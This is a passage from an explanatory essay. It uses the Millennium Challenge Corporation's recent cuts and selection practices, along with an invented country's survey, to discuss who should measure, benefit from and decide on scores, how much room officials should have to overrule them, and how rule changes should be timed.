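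The agency is now smaller and more openly tied to American interests. In August 2025 its board voted to end seven compact programmes and five threshold programmes, according to MCC's *Programmatic Updates*, which describes cost and design problems in the programmes in Lesotho and Malawi. MCC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $609 million, down from the $830 million Congress approved for 2026. It also says selection now includes an "America First lens". For Liberia, the agency was assessing whether a programme "would generate American returns" by supporting the critical minerals sector. The *Millennium Challenge Corporation Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) names 91 candidates, and the board is due to make its next selections in December 2026.

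### Who measures, who benefits and who decides

A score is easier to trust when different people measure it, benefit from it and act on it. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reviewers worked for the managers who wanted the data changed. An AI developer that tests its own model and decides whether to sell it has all three roles. MCC separates the roles better, since outside bodies supply the data, foreign governments receive the money and MCC's board makes the decision. But MCC also writes the rules, and its board has its own interests.

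In the invented country, the regional government should not run the satisfaction survey, because the result affects whether it can stay in power. The central government's statisticians would have the opposite conflict of interest if ministers wanted to take over the region. A statistical office whose head has a fixed term and whose budget neither government can cut would be safer, but it would cost more, and its interviewers might know less about local conditions than the region's own staff. Separating those who run the survey from those with a stake in its result also fails if one side can pay the other or if both answer to the same minister.

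The power to overrule the score needs similar limits. One is to let officials depart from it in only one direction. If a region has to score below 60 before ministers can consider a takeover, they can spare it when the score looks wrong, but they can't take over a region that passed. This limits favouritism without ending it, because ministers can still spare their allies. MCC's rules mostly work this way, since a country normally has to pass before the board will consider it. The board still has discretion over countries that pass, and it has repeatedly passed over small ones with good scores. Samoa met the criteria in six of nine years without being chosen for a compact.

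Anyone who overrules the score should publish the reasons and the evidence. MCC lists the kinds of extra information its board may consult, but in its first decade it did not routinely publish what the board had learned about each country, so outsiders could not tell whether a surprising decision corrected for an inaccurate score or rewarded an ally.

Changes to the rule itself should take effect only after a delay. MCC published its new criteria on 3 October 2025 and selected Ecuador on 17 December, less than eleven weeks later. By then, anyone with the existing data could have worked out roughly which countries the change would help. If new rules applied only two or three years after publication, the people who wrote them would find it harder to predict which countries would benefit, but governments would also have longer to learn how to game them.
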